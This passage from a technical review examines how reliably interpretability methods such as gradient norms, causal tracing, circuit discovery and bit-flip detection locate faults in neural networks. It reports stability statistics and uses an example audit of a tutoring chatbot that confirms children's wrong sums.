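The search found the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. A different neuron appeared in 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither neuron appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", also fell.

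This localisation is successful by the usual standards because the neuron is specific to plurals and has a causal effect. Yet switching off the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets. For factual questions, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

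The plural neuron also affected the word "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that it tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The label "plural neuron" would therefore fit the sentences an auditor used to find it, but not everything the neuron does.

ROME, by contrast, produced the intended answer in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in every case in a Llama 2 model, but its edits didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

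Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but reject their broader suggestion that understanding a model better may not help people change it. They attribute the poor results to the focus on feed-forward blocks and expect better results from methods that cover the whole circuit, including attention.

Memorised text raises a similar problem. Chang and colleagues (2024) built two tests of methods for locating the neurons behind a memorised passage. One, called INJ, plants the passage in chosen weights, so the correct location is known. The other, DEL, removes the neurons a method identifies and checks what the model forgets. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing those neurons often affected other memorised passages too. So even when a method finds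 the right neurons, removing them may not be a safe way to remove the passage.

### Trying every choice of layers

The most direct test of gradient norms as a guide to repair is a study of a small image classifier. In *A Physics-Based Diagnostic Pipeline for Neural Networks*, Pasichnyk (2026) first claimed that the norms identify the layers to retrain, then refuted the claim in a later version of the paper.

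Pasichnyk trained ResNet-18, a network with 11.2 million weights, to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cats, ships and frogs. The network misclassified 452 of the 10,000 test images. Using only these 452 images, he computed the gradient norm of each of the network's seven groups of layers and labelled every group above the median a "problem". The weight counts in the table follow from the network's design.

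| Layer group | Position | Weights | Gradient norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer3 | Middle | 2.1 million | 10.56 | Problem |
| conv1 | First layer | 1,728 | 9.14 | Problem |
| layer2 | Early middle | 526,000 | 8.58 | Problem |
| layer1 | Early | 148,000 | 7.43 | Normal |
| layer4 | Late | 8.4 million | 7.38 | Normal |
| bn1 | Rescales the output of conv1 | 128 | 4.99 | Normal |
| fc | Final classifier | 5,130 | 0.86 | Normal |

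Exactly three of any seven different norms are above the median, so this rule would find three problem groups in any network, however good. Version 2 of the paper described a clear gap between the problem groups and the rest, with the third-largest norm 1.4 times the fourth, but the norms in the table give a ratio of 1.15.

Version 2 also explained individual mistakes. It said that conv1 caused a horse to be classified as a bird because of a green background, and that layer3 caused the faces of cats and dogs to be confused. A gradient norm can't support these explanations, because it is a single number for a group of layers and doesn't show which visual feature caused the mistake.

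Pasichnyk then froze the other four groups and retrained the three problem groups for 30 passes through the training data. This corrected 55 of the test errors and introduced 49 new ones, for a net gain of 6. If each of those 104 changes had been equally likely to be a correction or a new error, the net result would have had a standard deviation of about 10, so a gain of 6 is well within one standard deviation of zero.

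The best repair in version 2 came from iKFAD, a training method that gives each weight its own friction. It retrained bn1, layer2 and layer3, with bn1 in place of conv1, and gave a net gain of 22. When Pasichnyk ran it again, the gain was 9, so a single run is a poor measure of how good a choice of layers is.

There are only 35 ways to choose three groups from seven, so for version 3 Pasichnyk tried them all. The results ranged from a net gain of 18 images to a net loss of 20. The triple selected by gradient norm ranked 11th. A random choice would do at least that well 11 times in 35, which gives a p-value of 0.31. Pasichnyk concludes that the selected triple is "merely average".

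One result of this kind can't show that gradient norms are worthless. A rule with a small real advantage could easily finish 11th, particularly when results vary so much between runs. The ranking was also somewhat related to the results, since triples on its favourable side gained 6.2 images on average and the others lost 1.4. But even the best triple raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Pasichnyk now calls this kind of repair a measurement instrument rather than a practical technique.

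### Can gradient norms show which layers to avoid?

Version 3 keeps the narrower claim that the bottom of the ranking gives a "reliable harm-avoidance signal", meaning that the groups with the lowest norms are the most harmful to retrain. This would be useful to an auditor even if the norms couldn't identify the best place for a repair.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Pasichnyk noticed it after seeing all 35 results, which come from a single trained copy of an image classifier. The results also overlap, because each group belongs to 15 of the 35 triples. One group that responds badly to retraining would therefore lower the scores of 15 triples, which would look like a broad pattern.

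The ranking also got one of its two lowest groups wrong. It placed bn1 sixth of seven, yet all three of the best triples include bn1, so an engineer who avoided the bottom two groups would have ruled out the three best repairs. The other low group is fc, the final classifier. There may be good reasons not to retrain a final classifier by itself or with a few other layers, but an engineer could learn that without computing any gradients.

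These results don't justify always retraining bn1 either. If the 35 results were in random order, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one of the seven groups appeared in all of the top three.

IRepair's results don't support the harm-avoidance claim either. When Imtiaz and colleagues trained the block with the lowest norm, toxicity stayed about the same, so the choice was ineffective rather than harmful. Their task and models were very different from Pasichnyk's, but a general rule for auditors would have to hold across such differences. To test the claim properly, Pasichnyk would need to specify the rule in advance and apply it to newly trained networks.

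### Why two optimisers gave the same answer

Pasichnyk's other main argument is that the same groups had the highest norms in two networks trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. He trained the original network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In that comparison, the Adam network made 647 errors and the original made 453, but conv1, layer2 and layer3 had the highest norms in both.

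Two random triples are identical 1 time in 35, or about 3%, so this agreement probably isn't luck. The iKFAD triple shares only two groups with the gradient triple, which is much weaker evidence. Of the 35 possible triples, 12 share exactly two groups with a given triple and one shares all three, so random triples share at least two groups 13 times in 35, or 37% of the time.

The exact match comes from only one pair of networks, both trained with the same seed. Pasichnyk argues that a perfect overlap is unlikely to depend on the seed. But the norms of layer2 and layer1 differ by only 15% in the original network, so a modest change could swap their order and break the match.

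Another, less interesting explanation for the agreement is that the norms depend mainly on the network's design. A norm adds up contributions from every weight in a group, so larger groups tend to score higher. Size can't be the whole explanation, because layer4 has most of the network's weights and ranks fifth, while conv1 ranks second with 1,728. Image networks also reuse each weight at many positions in the picture. Here, conv1 applies its weights at 1,024 positions and the main part of layer4 at 16. A weight's gradient is the sum over all its positions, which could give a small early layer a large norm.

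Pasichnyk takes the agreement as a sign that the norms measure a property of the architecture, and he sees this as a strength because the method should then work with any optimiser. For an auditor, it is a serious problem, because if the norms depended only on the architecture, the same three groups would rank highest in every ResNet-18, faulty or healthy. A simple check would be to compute the norms on correctly classified images. If conv1, layer2 and layer3 ranked highest there too, their high norms would have little to do with errors.

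The agreement didn't lead to a successful repair, either. Retraining the three groups in the Adam network corrected 146 errors and introduced 148.

### How many random choices are enough?

Pasichnyk could try every triple of layers because there were only 35. A language model with 32 layers has 4,960 triples, and retraining that many copies of a large model would be too expensive.

Fortunately, an auditor can estimate the null distribution, meaning the results a selection rule would get if it chose at random, from a sample. She makes N random choices, gives each the same repair, and counts the number b that do at least as well as the selected one. The p-value is:

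p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

A selection rule no better than chance would choose layers that beat three random choices a quarter of the time, so that result gives p = 0.25. Beating all of 19 random choices gives p = 0.05, and beating all of 99 gives p = 0.01. Pasichnyk warns against relying on "a handful of random picks" because that comparison had misled him.

For the tutoring chatbot, the auditor selected layer 15 of 24. She could test that choice by retraining each of the other 23 layers in turn and comparing the repairs. If layer 15 gave the best repair, the p-value would be 1/24, or about 0.04. If it ranked tenth, she would have no reason to name it in her verdict, however well the repair had worked.

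The random choices also have to be comparable with the selected one. In ResNet-18, the smallest triple has about 7,000 weights and the largest has 11 million, so retraining can change some triples far more than others. A selected set of layers might give a better repair just because it is large. The auditor should match random choices for size where she can, and tune the training settings equally carefully for each. She should also repeat the best repairs, because the one that scores highest in a noisy comparison usually does worse the second time, as the iKFAD triple did.

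### Repairs that depend on location

The choice of location can still matter. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted trained networks to new kinds of data by retraining only some of their layers. As Pasichnyk notes, this matched or beat retraining the whole network. The best layers to retrain depended on how the data had changed. For example, the first few layers worked best when the new images were corrupted by blur or noise.

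This is good evidence that where a repair is made can matter. It is weaker evidence for localisation by gradients, because a researcher can choose the same layers without gradients, either by trying different ones or by knowing that early layers handle raw pixels. An auditor often knows much less about a language model's fault. For example, nobody can say in advance which layers of the tutoring chatbot handle agreement with a child.

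Guo and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model to retrain to remove or change facts. Some methods chose components by their effect on the model's output. Another used earlier research into how models recall facts to choose the components that take part in looking up the fact. When the researchers retrained these lookup components, the changes held up better if the fact was requested in a different format, and the old information was harder to bring back by further training.

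This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit worked immediately and on paraphrases. An edit at the wrong layer may override a fact while leaving it in place for later training to recover. If so, the best test of a localisation is how long the repair lasts, which a quick retest would not show. Choosing the right place to edit also depended on knowing the mechanism, which researchers do for simple facts but not for most of the faults that would worry an auditor.

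Some failures may occur because the localisation is out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) criticises static localisation, in which researchers map a model once and then rely on that map while training changes the model. It reports that its own approach, future mechanistic localisation, performs better than methods based on gradients, interventions and circuits. The advantage remained when the update came from MEMIT's formula instead of ordinary training. IRepair's results also suggest that localisation can go out of date, since in two of three models IRepair worked far better when it chose a new block at each step.

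### Faults with a true location

The case for localisation is strongest when a fault has a definite location in the weights. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a hardware error or a deliberate attack can flip one of them. In a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number, flipping the first bit can turn 1 into −127. Changing that weight back to 1 restores the original model exactly.

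In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) planted faults of this kind in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. When they had a clean copy of the model, they compared its activations with the damaged model's, block by block, to find where they diverged. They then narrowed the search to a layer, a weight and a bit. This method found the damaged part in every case they list, and restoring the clean weights returned accuracy to its original level.

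Without a clean copy, they tested each block by making its contribution slightly stronger or weaker:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αFᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the input to block i, Fᵢ(hᵢ) is what the block adds, and α is normally 1. For each block, they tried eight values of α from 0.6 to 1.4 and added up the absolute changes in the loss. Raising α for a damaged block increased the loss sharply, while lowering it reduced the loss. They flagged a block if its total was far enough from the median for all blocks, relative to the usual spread.

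This method uses no gradients, so its success doesn't validate gradient scores. It identified the damaged block in all eight single-fault tests, four in each model, and both damaged blocks when Karamat and colleagues planted two faults in the smaller model. They then switched off the damaged block's contribution. The table gives accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Original | After the bit flip | Damaged block switched off |
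|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

These faults were easy to find. Karamat and colleagues chose bits that would do severe damage, using a method based partly on gradients. The questions have four options, so a model that scores 3% is doing far worse than guessing and is plainly broken. The tutoring chatbot, however, passes a general school quiz. Its fault comes from training, which may have changed millions of weights slightly, so it could agree with a child's wrong sum without any single weight being wrong.

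Karamat and colleagues ran their search on an undamaged copy of the smaller model, and no block exceeded the threshold, even when they set it at half the level used to detect the planted faults. IRepair's selection rule could not pass this check, because it always selects a block. The reported false-positive rate of 0% comes from repeated runs on one healthy model, so it shows little about how often the method would raise a false alarm on others.

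## Do findings hold across seeds, datasets and architectures?

Karamat and colleagues knew which bit they had flipped, so they could check their answer directly. When a fault comes from training, nobody knows its location in advance, so an auditor has to start with the weaker test of whether her method identifies the same components when she runs it again. What agreement would show depends on what she changes between runs.

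| What changes | What agreement would show |
|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | The finding is not an accident of the prompts she happened to collect |
| The wording of the prompts | The finding applies to the fault, not to one way of phrasing a question |
| The settings of the analysis | The finding does not depend on arbitrary choices |
| The training seed | The training recipe tends to produce the same mechanism each time |
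| The training data | The mechanism does not depend on one collection of text |
| The architecture or size | The mechanism is common to many language models |

An auditor who examines one chatbot needs agreement only in the first three rows, because she is judging one set of weights. The other rows matter if she wants to reuse a finding, such as by looking for last year's fault in the same place in this year's model. Agreement doesn't prove a finding correct in any row. For example, the matching layers in Pasichnyk's SGD and Adam networks may only reflect the networks' shared design.

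### How to measure agreement

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, there are 140 different connections in total, so the index is 60/140, or 0.43. In a model with 30,000 connections, this is far above chance, because two random sets of 100 would share only a third of a connection on average (100 × 100/30,000). Even so, each circuit has 40 connections that the other lacks.

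A single difference also lowers the index sharply when circuits are small. Two circuits of six connections that share five have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. When an auditor picks a single layer, as in the tutoring case, each comparison can only give 0 or 1, so she would do better to count how often each layer ranks first.

### A new sample of prompts

The most detailed study of this kind is Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and asked how much it would change with another sample. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

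Their main test was the bootstrap. They drew n prompts at random, allowing repeats, from a dataset of n prompts and ran the whole analysis on that sample. They did this 100 times and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index.

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
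| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 | Later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama 3.2, instructed | Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2, instructed | Later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, instructed | Verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

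The overall averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should average at least 0.8 over 100 bootstrap samples to count as stable. Two circuits of equal size score 0.8 when they share about 89% of their connections. Only GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuit meets the suggested threshold.

The gap between the first two columns is odd, because the bootstrap is meant to imitate collecting new data and so should give roughly the same variation. The conditions probably differed in some other way, since the quality of the circuits also differed. On the indirect-object task in the first Llama model, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on 15%. On verb agreement, both Llama models' circuits disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of prompts or more, however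 the data varied. Instability among circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour is weak evidence about how the model works. Better evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts and still averaged 0.67.

### Why the circuits change

Poor gradient estimates explain only part of this, because a connection's true effect also varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues also patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, on two tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

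An average over many prompts can still be useful. If a connection's effect has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. With EAP-like noise and a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 0.10. Both errors are small enough to distinguish the connection from one with no effect, but too large to distinguish it from a neighbour in the ranking with a mean of 0.97. If a method keeps only the top k connections, those close to the cutoff will swap places with each new sample.

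The auditor of the tutoring chatbot can run this check with little compute. She draws 200 prompts from her original 200, allowing repeats, then scores the layers again, and does this 100 times. If layer 15 ranks first 98 times, her choice of prompts didn't determine the result, but if it ranks first only 55 times, she should not name it alone.

### A better average

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes some of the variation to how EAP-IG combines its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, so it gives every blend of the two prompts equal weight, even if most of that change happens between two of the blends.

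Suppose the input moves from one prompt to the other in three equal steps. A connection's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the slope of the output during those steps is 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is (1/3 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets 1.11. Another connection with a constant slope and a true effect of 1 gets the correct score of 1, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks it below the first.

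Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each slope by the change during that step and adds the results:

Σₖ (slope at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

This gives 0.67 in the example. They prove that conductance ranks connections in the order of their patching effects when the output is a simple sum of separate branches. Real models combine their components in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there.

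The researchers tested CEAP on four models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights. For each of three tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit with each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, so an auditor who switched to CEAP could expect more repeatable results. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, though, so the results would not necessarily be more accurate.

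### Keeping only the stable parts

A different remedy is to discard whatever changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap this idea around any existing discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
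4. Keep the components that reliably appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, such as 95%, and leave out the rest.

In return, the auditor gets a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decision on each certified component would survive any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. For one task in GPT-2 small, they used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.99, which gives r = 50, or half of the 100 prompts. Deleting 99% of 100 prompts leaves one on average, so a connection survives only if it matters for nearly every individual prompt. The proof shows that a certified component would still get a majority of the votes on the edited dataset, which is slightly weaker than meeting the 95% threshold again.

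On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits answered every ordinary test prompt correctly with 38% to 75% fewer connections than EAP-IG's circuits. In an image classifier, certified circuits for single classes such as "African crocodile" averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. But this measure uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the whole network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%, though a bias towards the expected answer may explain part of the gap.

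Anani and colleagues also reran the circuit search on new kinds of images and compared the new circuits with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, though the overlap varied widely for both on one of the four image sets. They tested overlap only on image models. The guarantee also covers only edits to the dataset, so an auditor couldn't use it to predict what would happen in a model trained with another seed.

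### New wording

Paraphrasing changed the circuits relatively little in the study by Méloux and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues got more worrying results when they identified a circuit for each prompt individually. They used 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from different templates, such as "The teachers the parent" and "The senators like to watch television shows and". In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Pythia-160M also used different circuits for different templates, and so did both models on the other tasks.

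Both results can be right. A circuit averaged over a mixture of templates may stay the same when the mixture is reworded, even though the model never uses the whole circuit on any single prompt. An auditor could not then treat the averaged circuit as the mechanism behind a particular output.

A circuit from one template can also give the wrong answer on another. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 small favoured the right verb form by 12 percentage points on "The teachers the parent". The circuit found on that prompt favoured it by 7 points, but the circuit found on the sentence about senators favoured the wrong form by 22 points. The two circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. This is one pair chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often it occurs.

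They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested whether circuits for different templates merge in models trained to have very few nonzero weights. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap index between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model of similar quality. On a second coding task, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, removing more weights raised the overlap between templates but also between unrelated tasks, so overlap may have risen simply because the models had fewer parts for circuits to use.

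The tutoring chatbot could have the same problem. Layer 15 may produce the agreement when a child types a bare sum, and another layer may produce it in a word problem. The auditor should score the layers separately for each question format before she averages the scores.

An auditor should worry less about large swings in faithfulness from one prompt to the next. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the whole model's effect, so it can become very large when the model's effect is tiny. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.54, faithfulness is 1.08. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04, but faithfulness is 5. Wu and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and they recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing.

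### New settings

An auditor also has to choose a scoring method, a way of combining scores and a replacement value for patched activations. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the instructed Llama model. On the later-year task, six of the seven resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet one of them had 10 connections and another had 28, and they shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.09. The difference in size explains some of this, since two circuits of those sizes could score at most 0.36, but most of the disagreement is about which connections matter.

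The results look more consistent when many circuits are pooled. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and their ranked list shows four that appeared in more than 80% of them. The method did not reliably identify the exact circuit, but it consistently ruled out more than 98% of the connections. An auditor may therefore be able to defend the claim that a fault depends on something within a group of connections, even when the evidence doesn't support a more exact location.

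### Several circuits for one task

Settings aside, the same search can succeed in different parts of a model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their method gives every connection a switch and trains the switches by gradient descent. It rewards circuits that give the right answer with few connections and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

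On the indirect-object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each circuit produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.04 and about twice the 46 or so that random circuits of those sizes would share. They found similar pairs for every other task they tried, with Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11.

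However, the two circuits aren't fully independent. When Chen and colleagues ran the model without the first circuit's connections, it chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the model should have chosen correctly much more often. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when left on.

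Chen and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times from different random starting points, without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 connections and were almost always right, but of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. They took this as evidence that the circuits have no common core. But the number of connections shared by every run cannot rise as runs are added. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none, so the 20 shared connections are better evidence for a small core than against one.

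Their next experiment at first supports that reading. By repeatedly keeping only the connections that different circuits shared, they got down to 11 that still chose the right name over 90% of the time, and then to three that did so 87% of the time. When they barred the search from using those three, it could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the task by the order of the names, the search found good circuits without those three, both for prompts like "Mary and John ... John gave" alone and for prompts like "John and Mary ... John gave" alone. This fits the finding that models use different circuits for different templates.

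They also removed the three connections from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the three form a single chain from input to output, so removing one should already break the chain and removing a second should add little.

A looser test of success also produces more alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, edge pruning, with two goals. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an index of 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest index was 0.34. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from using too loose a test.

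They attribute the rest to the way a model adds up contributions from many connections, which lets different groups reach nearly the same total. Suppose the model picks the right name whenever that name's score exceeds 4, and five connections contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The connection contributing 5 is enough alone, but 4 and 1 together also give 5, as do 3 and 2. With thousands of connections, the number of possible groups is enormous. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap must exist under certain assumptions, including that the contributions add up approximately linearly.

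### What counts as the same component in another model?

Attention heads with the same number in separately trained models need not be similar, even if the models differ only in their seed. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in a layer, together with all their weights, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The same is true of neurons within a feed-forward block. Layers do have a fixed order, but matching them by number can fail when architectures differ in depth, since a layer in the deeper model may have no counterpart in the shallower one.

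*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) offers five ways to match components between models. Two components might correspond because they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights.

He tested these ideas on heads that attend to the previous token, using several seeds of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. The heads developed on very similar schedules across seeds, but their positions matched less well. In larger models, this kind of attention appeared earlier and grew faster. In a new training run, an auditor could probably find such a head by its behaviour, but might not find it in the same location.

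Attending to the previous token is a basic skill that most language models need, so it is an easy case. A fault such as agreeing with wrong sums could depend much more on chance events in training. Matching components across models by function also makes it easier to find agreement between models, because some head in any model will attend to the previous token more than the others do. The auditor should therefore set a threshold in advance for how strongly a component must perform its function.

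### New seeds, data and sizes

Much of this work uses the models from *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training text. Performance and the phases of training were highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. But similar learning curves don't imply similar circuits, because two models can learn a skill at the same time and equally well using different components.

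In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found evidence that mechanisms carry over across training and model size. They followed circuits for simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The abilities and the types of component behind them emerged after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads gained or lost roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description such as "some heads copy the name that appeared once" may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of the heads that do it.

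Most of the evidence on changes in training data comes from fine-tuning. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how a Llama model with 7 billion weights tracks which object is where. The original model and its fine-tuned versions used mainly the same circuit. This is encouraging for an auditor re-examining a chatbot after an update. It is a mild test, though, because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and keeps its attention heads in the same places, unlike a model trained from scratch on other text.

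An exact location found in one architecture is unlikely to transfer to another. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, for example, the blocks that mattered most for toxicity were much nearer the output in a Qwen model than in a Llama one. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models they tested than in GPT-2 small. They suggest that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models, but their comparison changes the model family along with the size, and their largest model has only 1 billion weights.

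### Does instability refute a localisation?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish estimator instability, where the answer changes with the data or settings, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not determine a single answer. Non-identifiability would produce instability, but so would noise, so their results don't prove that the true circuit is ambiguous.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation of a behaviour. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but the result shows that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, so better methods will not necessarily find one.

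The sources of instability call for different responses. Noise should shrink as the auditor adds prompts, and CEAP's improvement over EAP-IG suggests that some of it is avoidable. Differences between templates won't shrink, because they reflect what the model does. Anani and colleagues treat unstable components as irrelevant and remove them, which is sensible if they come from quirks of the dataset. Removing them would be a mistake if two components shared a function. Each might appear in half of the circuits, fail the 95% test and be left out of the report, even though the fault depended on both.

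Whether an explanation must be unique depends on the claim. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the possibility that an explanation need only predict a model's behaviour and allow people to change it. By that standard, two different circuits could both be acceptable, and a developer who wants a working repair may not care which one an engineer used. An auditor who writes that layer 15 *made* the model confirm wrong sums is claiming more, because she implies that the other layers did not.

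Suppose layer 15 ranks first in 55 of her 100 bootstrap runs and layer 9 ranks first in the other 45. The two layers may have similar scores, in which case more prompts should separate them. They may handle different kinds of question, which she can check by scoring bare sums and word problems separately. Or both may contribute to every bad reply, which she can check by patching them one at a time and then together.

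## Can these methods find a fault that nobody has described?

Every score in the tutoring audit has depended on the complaints about wrong sums, because an auditor has to choose a prompt and an output before she can compute a gradient. If she chooses the probability of "yes" after a wrong sum, the gradient describes only that probability.

Scoring a large sample of ordinary replies may not reveal other faults, because the faulty part of the model may be inactive in all of them. Suppose a neuron responds to a rare trigger, and t measures how strongly a prompt matches that trigger:

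score for the bad reply = ordinary part + 5 × ReLU(t − 1)

On ordinary prompts, t and the neuron's activation are both 0. Patching the neuron from one ordinary prompt to another replaces 0 with 0, so activation patching and attribution patching both give it an attribution of zero. The neuron's weights also have a gradient of zero, because ReLU is flat there. On a prompt with t = 3, the neuron adds 10 to the score, and most attribution methods would find it. But an auditor who has that prompt and recognises the reply as bad has already found the fault.

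Attribution could still reveal an unknown fault if it showed that a model had reached a right answer for a bad reason, as with the image models that identified fish by the fishermen's fingers. Researchers first tested this idea on image classifiers.

### Unknown shortcuts in image models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class paired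 with that signal, and as healthy if no signal moved more than 10%.

They then used four gradient methods to make heat maps of the important pixels, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. The table gives the scores on tagged images, first for the faulty network and then for the healthy one.

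| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

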